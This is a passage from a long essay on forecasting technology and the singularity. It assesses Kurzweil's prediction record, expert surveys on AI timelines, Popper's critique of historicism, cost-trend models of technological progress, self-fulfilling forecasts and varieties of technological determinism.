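Vague wording matters even more. Kurzweil predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" and marked this correct, citing music players that people pinned to their shirts and a jacket with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. He also maintained that three-dimensional chips were in common use by 2009. Rennie cites a forecast from a 2008 market survey that such chips would have about a quarter of the memory market by 2015, but only about 6 percent of the rest of the chip market. Rennie's main complaint is that Kurzweil is inconsistent about how literally his predictions should be read. Kurzweil calls critics myopic when they take his words literally, but he defended a prediction about displays that project images into the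 eye by pointing out that he never said they would be common.

Some of the disagreement is about how much a delay matters. Kurzweil predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. IBM planned to start such a machine in 2012, which Kurzweil regards as a small delay. But by his own account, the IBM machine would be nearly eight times as fast as the fastest computer of 2010. If speed doubles every year, a forecast that is three years early is eight times too high.

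Predictions that came true late explain little of the gap between the 86 percent success rate Kurzweil gave himself and the 42 percent Armstrong's volunteers gave him. Without the 12 predictions he rated "essentially correct", his figure would still be 78 percent, and the volunteers also accepted anything that had come true by 2011. Most of the gap must come from how Kurzweil and the volunteers interpreted words such as "commonly" and from what they knew about the products on sale.

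The result also depends on how the ratings are combined. The 24 percent for 2019 is a share of all the ratings. The 3 percent comes from averaging the ratings for each statement, since only 3 of the 105 statements have an average that rounds to "true".

Many of the predictions also depend on one another. All the volunteers who rated them agreed that five statements about 2019 were false, and all five describe convincing virtual reality, from three-dimensional phone calls to simulated touch. Kurzweil's one mistake about virtual reality therefore produced five false predictions. Similarly, several of his correct predictions for 2009 came from the single insight that computers would get smaller.

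The largest gap in these gradings is that they lack a baseline. Admirers often credit Kurzweil with foreseeing the internet because his 1990 book described portable computers as gateways to worldwide information services. Rennie points out that in 1987 people in France were already using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. A forecaster who simply expected Minitel to spread would have earned the same credit. Volunteers gave their highest accuracy rating for 2019 to the prediction that the existence of a human underclass would still be an issue, which also required only that an existing condition continue.

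Grading other forecasters in the same way can partly substitute for a baseline. The grader who gave Kurzweil 7 percent gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 percent, so by that standard Kurzweil is ordinary for his profession. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 percent, mostly by betting against other people's dramatic predictions. Someone who makes bold predictions should therefore expect a lower hit rate than someone more cautious. Armstrong thought even 30 percent was well above chance for predictions as specific as Kurzweil's, and called him an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment.

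That seems fair to me as a summary of the 2009 grades, but nobody has worked out what chance would be.

### Kurzweil's defence

Kurzweil objects that his critics pick out a handful of failures and ignore more than a hundred successes. This is a reasonable complaint about the blogger's list of seven, but not about Armstrong's volunteers, who covered every prediction for 2009.

Kurzweil also argues that he made his predictions for decades, not single years, and that his opponents think he is wrong by decades or centuries. In a film he made, a computer fails the Turing test in 2029, so Mitch Kapor wins their bet, but the computer passes in 2033. Kurzweil asks whose vision of the future would have been correct. Comparing rival forecasts is a sound way to judge them, and if the rival forecast is "not this century", his would plainly have been closer.

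The argument works less well for the "essentially correct" predictions for 2009. Kurzweil gave himself credit for them in 2010 because he expected them to come true soon, so he was using new forecasts to grade old ones. He writes that he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing. An inventor who launched a product in 2009 for customers who arrived in 2012 could easily have gone bankrupt.

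Some readers of the 2020 results suggested that Kurzweil is right about what will happen but wrong about how fast. A fixed ten-year delay would move his singularity from 2045 to 2055. If events take twice as long as he expects, the forty years between his 2005 book and 2045 become eighty, and the date moves to 2085. The 2019 grades are worse than the 2009 grades, which fits a growing delay better than a fixed one, but also fits the simpler explanation that distant predictions have more ways to go wrong.

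Kurzweil's forecasts were most accurate on software. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noted that speech recognition, live captions and phone translation became good enough only shortly before 2019, and that few people in 1999 would have expected them from the methods of the time. Kurzweil also predicted that large neural networks would be widely used. His forecasts on virtual reality and on hardware such as carbon-nanotube chips were much less accurate.

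Kurzweil's record on biology is also poor. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to human life expectancy every year. American life expectancy was then rising by about a fifth of a year annually. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, thirteen years away.

### Adams, Simon and Vinge

Forecasts of a transformation go back more than a century. In an essay dated January 1909 and published in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Henry Adams divided history into phases and assumed that the length of each, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. He gave the Mechanical Phase 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The Electric Phase would then last about 17.5 years and the Ethereal Phase about four, which would "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". If the Mechanical Phase lasted a century longer, that limit would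 come in about 2025.

Adams called the effect of that extra century negligible because it hardly changes the length of the last phase, but it moves the date by a hundred years. A worse problem is that the result of his square-root rule depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, or five years. Counted in months, the Electric Phase would have ended in 1905 and the Ethereal Phase later the same year, before Adams wrote the essay. He was unsure what the limit would look like, and allowed for either an endless stationary period or a change as great as that from water to vapour.

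Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. They were still far from it in 1985. In 1958 he and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the champion until 1997. Kurzweil correctly predicted in his 1990 book that this would happen by 1998. By 1990 programmers could follow the rising ratings of chess programs, whereas Simon and Newell had almost no trend to extend.

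Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. No such intelligence existed by the end of 2023, but he predicted only the means to create it. If someone builds one soon with the chips and training methods of 2023, he could say that the means existed on time. His other statement, that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, is easier to judge. He was right that it would not come before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away.

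### Dates from AI experts

Kurzweil, Adams and Vinge were not AI researchers, but Armstrong and Sotala (2012) concluded that experts' predictions of human-level AI were indistinguishable from everyone else's. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* used a database of predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI, and reduced each of those to a single year. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 34 percent put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 39 percent of the 33 non-expert predictions. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

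They also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan, so the theory failed.

The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the database never recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. As a result, five people, including Kurzweil and Good, appeared in both groups. Armstrong agreed and produced a new breakdown that separates researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, from other AI researchers.

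| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups clearly differ, although the data are sparse. This does not mean the experts are more accurate, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. Two findings from the 2012 paper still hold: experts disagree widely, often by fifty years, and dates about twenty years away are popular. Such dates looked suspicious in 2012 because people had been predicting AGI "in twenty years" ever since the 1950s. But 10 to 25 years from 2010 is 2020 to 2035, which now looks reasonable. If AGI does arrive in that period, the correct forecasts won't be evidence of foresight, because anyone who always says "twenty years" will eventually be right.

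Grace went on to run large surveys of AI researchers, which asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. In the 2023 survey the date moved forward to 2047, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The 2022 survey came a few months before ChatGPT's release, so researchers seem to have changed their minds only after seeing the progress. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the combined answer was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap between the two answers suggests that many researchers had no settled view.

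### Forecasts that were too slow

Simon expected too much too soon, but many recent forecasters have made the opposite mistake. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants, including experts in the subjects of the questions and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on earlier questions. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that participants had given to what happened in AI.

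| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Scored as a yes-or-no forecast, the 2.3 percent probability for the Olympiad gold has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1, and the experts' 8.6 percent has a score of 0.84. The four outcomes all depend on progress in language models, much as Kurzweil's five failures all concerned virtual reality, so one mistake may account for most of the forecasting errors.

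The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The participants also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy but still did not beat the trend rule. This somewhat supports Kurzweil's habit of extending trends, at least over three years and for things people can count. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that the rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities.

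In the tournament, participants who were more accurate on the short-run questions did not hold systematically different views from less accurate participants about the risks to humanity by 2100. Accuracy over three years was therefore little help in choosing between forecasts for the rest of the century.

Experts may again have underestimated the pace of AI progress in a survey that began in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The seven Millennium Prize Problems are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The 277 experts answered in August and September 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

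One of the seven was solved about fourteen months later. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the company's AI, Claude, had helped to find (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the same problem as an example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict, and thought the problem's age hinted that a solution was probably not close.

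The experts' 60 percent forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16 because the event happened before 2040. The score doesn't reflect how surprisingly early it happened. If the chance was the same every year, 60 percent by 2040 implies only about 7 percent by November 2026. One such surprise proves little, but it supports the same conclusion as the tournament.

The panel's members disagree widely about what comes next. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Most of the forecasts are far more modest than AI company leaders' claims that superintelligence is imminent. Given the record of the past few years, this gap is weaker evidence against those claims than it would have been in 2020.

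### What a hit in 2029 would prove

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI has gained much support since 2020 but is still earlier than most surveyed experts expect. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave a 9 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1 percent. Both groups underestimated AI progress on the questions resolved so far, so these figures are probably too low.

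The Turing-test version of the claim looks strongest. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a humanlike character, the judges took it for the human 73 percent of the time. The bet with Kapor requires two-hour interviews, which give a judge far more chances to identify the machine.

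The broader claim, that an AI will do everything any human being can do, is further from being met. OpenAI's agents still fail at many research tasks that take a person a few hours, and the claim also covers physical work.

If AI meets both versions in 2029, Kurzweil would deserve credit for the date, which he published in 1999 and never changed. But a forecast can come true for reasons unrelated to the argument behind it. For example, he predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely by 2019, which became true only in 2020, because of the pandemic.

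If Kurzweil's 2029 date proves correct, it will not be entirely luck, since he expected cheap computing to make capable software possible, and it did. A correct date would support that idea and count against the many experts who expected a much longer wait. It would give less support to the rest of his derivation. Computing power per dollar has grown more slowly than his formula predicted, and companies have made up the difference by spending far more and by training networks on text instead of copying the brain. The date would therefore be correct partly because errors cancelled out.

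It would also do little to support Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045. His singularity requires tiny machines that connect living brains to computers, so it depends on biology and new kinds of hardware, where his predictions have been least accurate.

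## Unknown discoveries and forecasts that change their own outcome

Most critics of singularity forecasts dispute the data, the curves or the forecaster's record. Two more general arguments would apply even if all of those were sound. The first is that nobody can foresee future discoveries. The second is that people act on forecasts, which can change the outcome.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

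The philosopher of science Karl Popper used the word "historicism" for the belief that social science can discover laws of history and use them to foretell what comes next. His main target was Marxism. In the 1957 preface to his book *The Poverty of Historicism*, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes at length, he claimed to have refuted historicism on strictly logical grounds. The core of the argument is:

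1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper thought the second premise was convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Someone who had worked out in 1957 how the internet would operate would have made the discovery then. Popper admitted that this was not a proof, but he had developed one separately and published it in 1982. It was meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

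He ruled out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge influences it, and he accepted that economists can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. The argument still applies to Kurzweil's and Vinge's forecasts, since few events would depend on new knowledge as heavily as a singularity.

### Trends and laws

Popper's other objection was that historicists mistake trends for laws. He gave the example of a thread that breaks under any weight over one pound, and so will break under a two-pound weight. This prediction combines a law, which anyone can test on more threads, with initial conditions (this particular thread and weight). A trend only describes what has happened so far, and it lasts as long as the conditions behind it. Marx had described a trend towards accumulating means of production, but Popper thought it unlikely to continue in a rapidly shrinking population.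 Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* includes his advice to keep trying to imagine conditions under which a trend would disappear.

The engineers who projected infinite population for 2026 could have used this advice, because their trend depended on birth rates staying high.

Several writers have applied Popper's criticism to Kurzweil. He calls his own trend a law, traces it back to the beginning of the universe and, as Fisher and Severini note, describes the Singularity as our "destiny". *Googling the Future* objects that Kurzweil writes about what "will" happen without even a cautionary "may". A 2017 blog post, *The same old historicism, now on AI*, objects only to futurists presenting their predictions as science, not to the predictions themselves.

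The systems theorist Graeme Snooks made the charge of unscientific historicism in 2020, but according to *As Big as it Gets*, he himself holds that each major biological or technological transformation took a third as long as the one before. Such intervals add up to a finite total, so anyone who extended the pattern into the future would, like Kurzweil, get a date for a singularity from a single history.

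The charge against Kurzweil is only partly fair. He offers a mechanism for his trend, and Popper accepted that explained trends exist. Kurzweil also points out that computing power kept growing through two world wars and the Great Depression. This is good evidence that the trend can survive wars and slumps, but it doesn't show that it can survive other changes, such as an end to the exponential growth in spending that his derivation assumes.

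Popper also distinguished prophecy from what he called technological prediction. A warning that a typhoon is coming is a prophecy, because nobody can stop a typhoon. A statement that a shelter needs buttresses to survive the typhoon is a technological prediction, because it tells people how to get a result they want. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places speculation about a singularity on the border between the two, since people would build the machines but could not understand what followed. Kurzweil's date reads like the typhoon warning, although the event he predicts depends on what people build.

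### Forecasting performance without knowing the invention

The second premise of Popper's argument is true of the content of discoveries but much less convincing for their effects. A teacher can't know what a student will write in next month's exam but may predict the mark quite well. Similarly, the experts who thought AI would probably help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 did not need to know the proof.

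Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested whether forecasters can do this with the cost of technologies. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each forecast, they chose a past date and used only the five most recent yearly changes in a technology's cost up to then to predict its cost up to 20 years ahead. They compared 6,391 such forecasts with the actual costs.

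Their model is a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then each year

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K, the technology's volatility. Shocks accumulate, so an unusually bad year leaves the cost higher in every later year. The variance of the error in a forecast τ years ahead, based on m years of changes, is roughly

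K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which add K² to the variance in each of the τ years. The second comes from error in the estimated drift. An average over m years has a variance of K²/m, and extending it over τ years multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ².

Solar panels, for example, cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15 from 33 years of cost changes.

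| Forecast made in 2013 | 5 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast, per watt | $0.50 | $0.11 |
| Variance from future shocks | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Variance from misjudging the drift | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Standard deviation of the logarithm | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| 95 percent range | $0.24 to $1.02 | $0.02 to $0.61 |
| 95 percent range, allowing for correlated shocks | $0.19 to $1.28 | $0.01 to $1.12 |

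The last row corrects the simple formula, which gives too narrow a range. In the tests, the average squared error was about twice what the formula predicts, which Farmer and Lafond attribute to shocks that tend to resemble those of the year before. With the correction, the 20-year range covers a factor of about a hundred. The forecast is still informative, since it gives only about a 5 percent chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

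The same corrected formula can give a margin of error for hardware forecasts like Kurzweil's. In 38 years of data, the price of transistors fell by about 39 percent a year, with a volatility of 0.24. A forecast of that price 19 years ahead, from 2026 to 2045, could be wrong by a factor of about 33 in either direction. At the average pace of progress, this means the date at which hardware reached a given threshold would be uncertain by about seven years each way, even if the old trend continued with its usual ups and downs.

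The test probably makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full history to decide which ones were improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. For example, they dropped nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. Over the longest horizons, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Wright's law links a product's cost to the total number made so far. Such production data don't provide much of an independent check, because forecasts from Wright's law usually err in the same direction as a simple time trend and by a similar amount, according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017).

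Even so, these results refute the second premise if it covers measurable performance. People could make useful forecasts of the price of solar panels without foreseeing any particular manufacturing method. But this forecasting method needs a past record to extend, so it could not have predicted the first solar cell. Popper's argument still applies to inventions that start a new trend.

### From prices to society

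Farmer and Lafond know how far to trust their forecasts because they have thousands to check, and because a watt is the same quantity in every year. A forecast that technology will transform human affairs has no agreed unit and only one human history to test it on. Popper compared this to observing one caterpillar. However carefully someone watched it, they could not predict that it would become a butterfly unless they had seen other caterpillars change.

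Forecasts of how much people will use a technology are less precise than forecasts of its price. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) presents a tested forecasting method for technologies whose use follows an S-curve. Its median forecast is that solar panels will supply about 85 trillion kilowatt-hours a year by 2050, roughly as much as all the useful energy the world consumes today. The 90 percent range runs from 18 to 290 trillion, a factor of sixteen.

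That range is wide, but it can be checked against the result in 2050. How a society uses so much cheap electricity depends on laws, wars and tastes that are not in the data. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, treats S-curves as observed regularities, not as causes or universal laws, and warns that using them carelessly turns politically contested processes into "stories of inevitability".

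INET Oxford, the institute behind this research, is now extending it to how fast AI improves and spreads. This could produce forecasts, with tested margins of error, of how well AI systems perform and how many people use them. Those forecasts would not predict what human life will be like.

### Forecasts that help to bring about what they predict

Companies that make and buy solar panels respond to forecasts about them. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the Greek king whose father abandoned him as a baby because of a prophecy and so caused the events that fulfilled it.

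The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the effect its better-known name in his 1948 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. He defined it as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it come true. His example is a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors, they all rush to withdraw their money, and since no bank keeps all its deposits in cash, it fails. The depositors then take the failure as proof of the rumour. Merton contrasted this with Halley's comet, because predicting its return doesn't affect its orbit.

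Moore's law is the standard example in technology of a forecast that affects its own outcome. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed the trend in 1965 and forecast that it would continue for ten years. From the 1990s until 2016, industry groups published roadmaps that assumed progress would continue at about that pace and listed the tools and materials suppliers would need to have ready by each date. A chipmaker that planned for slower progress could expect its rivals to overtake it, and a toolmaker that missed a date could lose its customers. Moore later called the law more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

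It is hard to tell how much difference the target made. Companies working to meet a schedule could explain the eighteenfold rise in research effort on chips, but so could growing sales. A shared timetable might also have made progress steadier. Among Farmer and Lafond's technologies, faster improvement usually goes with higher volatility, and the line they fitted predicts a volatility of 0.40 for transistor prices, compared with an actual figure of 0.24. But memory chips, from the same industry, were no steadier than predicted (0.38 against 0.36), and hard drives, whose progress doesn't depend on transistor density, were also steadier than predicted (0.32 against 0.46). Costs also fell exponentially for PVC and dozens of other chemicals that had no famous law predicting it.

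Fisher and Severini make a similar claim about AI. People who believe that AGI is inevitable also tend to believe that whoever builds it first will gain an enormous advantage, so companies and states race to be first. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. They trace the point about competition to Vinge, who used it to argue that a singularity would come whatever people decided. Fisher and Severini conclude instead that governments and companies would have more room to choose if they were less sure of the outcome.

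The argument is plausible, but Fisher and Severini don't measure how much of the investment in AI comes from this belief and how much from ordinary hopes of profit. Depositors can ruin Merton's bank by belief alone, but investors who believe in AGI can't make an impossible machine work by paying for chips and researchers. Their belief can affect when AGI arrives, if it is possible at all. This makes Kurzweil's date for human-level AI harder to score. If AI does everything a person can do by 2029, and some of the money for it came from people persuaded by such forecasts, part of his success would be due to influence rather than foresight.

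### Warnings that people heed

A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Popper gave the example of a public prediction that share prices will rise for three days and then fall. Investors who believe it will sell on the third day, so prices fall a day early. Merton's example, from 1936, was Marx's prediction that wealth would become ever more concentrated and workers ever poorer. Socialists who spread this message encouraged workers to form unions, which slowed the process Marx had described.

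A warning is usually meant to change the outcome it predicts. Before the year 2000, engineers warned that computers which stored years as two digits would fail when 99 became 00. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. This could be because people heeded a correct warning or because the warning was exaggerated. Comparing places that reacted differently can help show which explanation is right. Some countries that spent far less also had few serious failures, which suggests that the warning was at least partly exaggerated. This kind of comparison will not be possible for a warning about the whole world.

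Warnings about AI have already changed what some officials do. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Fisher and Severini report that less than two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited AI developers' warnings when he proposed steps towards global AI governance. If governments act on such warnings and no catastrophe follows, the forecasters will look wrong to anyone who ignores the governments' response. Forecasters can guard against this by making conditional forecasts, giving one probability of catastrophe if nobody acts and another if governments adopt a particular policy. Only the forecast whose condition is met can then count for or against them.

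### When a public forecast can still be correct

Two papers published in 1954 showed that a public forecast can be accurate even if people react to it and each correction provokes a new reaction. Herbert Simon, the AI pioneer, wrote one about elections, and the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote the other, mainly about prices.

Suppose a candidate would win 54 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but some voters like to help an underdog. For every point above 50 in a published forecast, the candidate loses half a point. A pollster who publishes 54 will be wrong, because the candidate then gets 52. If the forecast is x, the result is

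f(x) = 54 − 0.5 · (x − 50)

The pollster needs a number for which f(x) = x. That number is 52.7, and if the pollster publishes it, the candidate gets 52.7 percent.

Simon showed that at least one forecast will match the result if the reaction to forecasts is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a jump in the result. A vote share must lie between 0 and 100, so the result can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 100. As the forecast rises, the result changes without jumps, so the two must be equal at some point from 0 to 100.

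The same reasoning applies to the probability that a singularity will happen by 2045, which also has to lie between 0 and 100 percent. But the reaction to a forecast may not be continuous. Suppose the risk of some disaster is 40 percent if governments do nothing, but they will impose a ban that cuts it to 5 percent if the published forecast is 30 percent or higher. Then no published forecast can be correct, because any number below 30 leaves the risk at 40 percent and any other number lowers it to 5. Millions of voters have different thresholds, so their combined reaction is fairly smooth, but a handful of governments and AI companies could produce a jump like this one.

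There may also be more than one correct forecast. In Merton's example, either "the bank will survive" or "the bank will fail" can come true if depositors believe it. An influential forecaster who picks one is also choosing the outcome. The same could happen with AI if a forecast of early AGI attracts the money that makes it early, while a forecast of late AGI leaves the field short of funds.

Finally, the theorems prove that a correct public forecast exists, but not that anyone can find it. The pollster in the example had to know both the 54 percent and the strength of the underdog effect. Pollsters can estimate these from earlier elections, but nobody has measured how investors, companies and governments change their plans in response to a date for the singularity. Grunberg and Modigliani also assumed that the forecaster could already make a correct private forecast. Their result therefore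 answers the objection that people react to forecasts, but not Popper's objection, which would apply even to a private forecast.

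## What technological determinism claims

Technological determinism usually means the view that technology will take the same course however people react to a forecast. If that is true, forecasters don't have to worry about those reactions. But the term covers several different claims, and some of them leave plenty of room for choice.

### Two separate claims

Technological determinism covers two claims. The autonomy thesis is that technology develops by its own logic, with little influence from society. The shaping thesis is that technology shapes society. A person can accept either without the other.

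The American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas argued for technological autonomy in 1922. They thought once a society has the components of an invention, someone will combine them. "Given the boat and the steam engine," they asked, "is not the steamboat inevitable?" The steamboat could have been inevitable even if it had hardly changed anyone's life.

The historian Lynn White argued that technology shapes society when he traced feudalism to the stirrup. A rider with stirrups could strike hard without falling off, which made cavalry charges devastating. But horses, armour and training were expensive, so society reorganised to support a class of landed warriors. The sociologists MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) answer in *Introductory essay* that the stirrup may have had this effect among the Franks but had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest. Other conditions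 also mattered, such as a decline in trade that left land as the only reliable source of wealth.

MacKenzie and Wajcman think the shaping thesis is partly true but often too simple. They reject the autonomy thesis and think it does harm because it encourages people to ask how to adapt to new technology instead of how to influence it.

### Heilbroner's argument

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) defended qualified versions of both theses. He started from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. Heilbroner asked whether the steam-mill had to come after the hand-mill, and whether it produced the industrial capitalist.

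He believed that inventions come in a fixed order, with technology following "one and only one grand avenue of advance" in any society interested in developing it. As evidence, he noted that different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, that technology rarely makes sudden leaps, and that scientists are willing to predict its general capabilities 25 or even 50 years ahead. He admitted that this was far from proof.

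Heilbroner also gave two reasons why technologies should appear in a fixed order. Building one requires knowledge, which accumulates gradually, and industries that can make the parts. Hero of Alexandria made a toy steam engine in antiquity, but a useful one required large, accurately shaped iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble fitting a piston to a cylinder in the eighteenth century.

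These reasons are stronger than the evidence, but they only show that some inventions must come before others. The same early inventions can still lead to many different later ones. Heilbroner also said that a fixed order does not give "future timetables of technical discovery", so his argument would not support a date such as 2045 even if it were entirely correct.

Heilbroner argued that machines determine what kinds of workers a society needs and how it supervises them. Workers in the steam-mill needed less skill than those in the craft workshop, but had to be at the factory whenever the machinery was running. But the Soviet Union used much the same machines as capitalist countries, so he thought Marx should have written "industrial manager" instead of "industrial capitalist". He expected the computer to give us "the technician and the bureaucrat", but couldn't say whether capitalists or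 commissars would be in charge.

Heilbroner limited determinism to a particular period of history, when markets spread new technology quickly and governments had few ways to control it. He thought more public control would make the problem less pressing. In a review of a 1994 book that reprinted his 1967 article, the social scientist Brian Martin reports that Heilbroner added a chapter in which he backtracked towards a "soft determinism", where technology and society influence each other. This was a small change, because in 1967 he had already recommended soft determinism about the effect of machines on social relations, and had accepted that rewards and government support influence where technology advances.

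### Hard determinism, soft determinism and momentum

*Does Technology Drive History?*, edited by Smith and Leo Marx (1994), collects thirteen essays on technological determinism. The distinction between hard and soft determinism is central to the book. According to the course notes *Technological Determinism (MSTU 4020; Week 2)*, hard determinism is the view that the power to change society comes from technological advances themselves. Soft determinism treats technology as one influence alongside social, economic, political and cultural ones.

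Soft determinism is easy to accept, because few people believe that technology has no influence at all. Historians use the term for the view that technology influences the outcome without fixing it, so it isn't determinism in the philosopher's sense. William James, who introduced the term in the nineteenth century, used it for the view that causes fix every event but people are still free.

In the same book, the political scientist Bruce Bimber separates three views that all go by the name of technological determinism:

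- The nomological view is that the laws of nature and the present state of technology allow only one future for society.
- The normative view is that people have come to judge technology by efficiency and productivity alone, and leave politics and ethics out.
- The unintended-consequences view is that nobody can foresee what a technology will do to society.

Bimber concludes that only the nomological view is both technological and deterministic. The other views fall short because norms of efficiency belong to people, who could adopt others, and because a surprising consequence may still have been avoidable. Even the nomological view qualifies only if "technology" means the artefacts themselves, since including the way people organise production makes society part of the supposed cause. Martin found it hard to name any historian of technology who holds the nomological view.

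The historian Thomas Hughes offered an alternative to determinism that still explains why some technologies are so hard to change. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) compares the electricity supply of London and Chicago early in the twentieth century. Chicago had a single system with a few large power stations. London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and ten different frequencies, so a Londoner might use different kinds of electricity at home, at the office and in the street. British engineers were as capable as those in Chicago, but Parliament had passed laws that kept electrical systems within the boundaries of local authorities, which wanted to be able to regulate them.

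Politics shaped the technology in London, but Hughes thought the influence runs more strongly the other way once a system is large. He called this technological momentum. The blog post *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) traces the idea to his 1983 book on electrification, *Networks of Power*. A large system has investors' money in it, and workers' careers and other businesses depend on it. Growth can also bring technical advantages. *Momentum* explains that electricity companies become more efficient when they serve a wide area where people need power at different times of day. Hughes thought that a combination of accidents, disasters and changes of heart could still alter the course of a system with great momentum.

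Because technologies gain momentum, how autonomous they are depends on their age. People may be able to influence a technology when it is young but find it very difficult to redirect later, so the difficulty of changing an old system doesn't show that its course was fixed from the start.

Allan Dafoe, in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), treats determinism as a family of claims that differ on how autonomous technology is and how strongly it shapes society. He argues that supporters and critics of determinism may both be right at different scales. A historian who studies one laboratory for a year will find arguments, accidents and choices, while someone who compares whole societies over centuries may find that most adopted similar technologies, which Dafoe attributes partly to military and economic competition.

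### Inevitability, fatalism and predictability

Determinism, inevitability, fatalism and predictability are different claims, and different evidence would refute each. Critics often confuse determinism with the other three.

| Claim | Applied to a singularity | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | Present conditions allow only one future, and it includes a singularity | Proof that the same conditions could lead to different futures |
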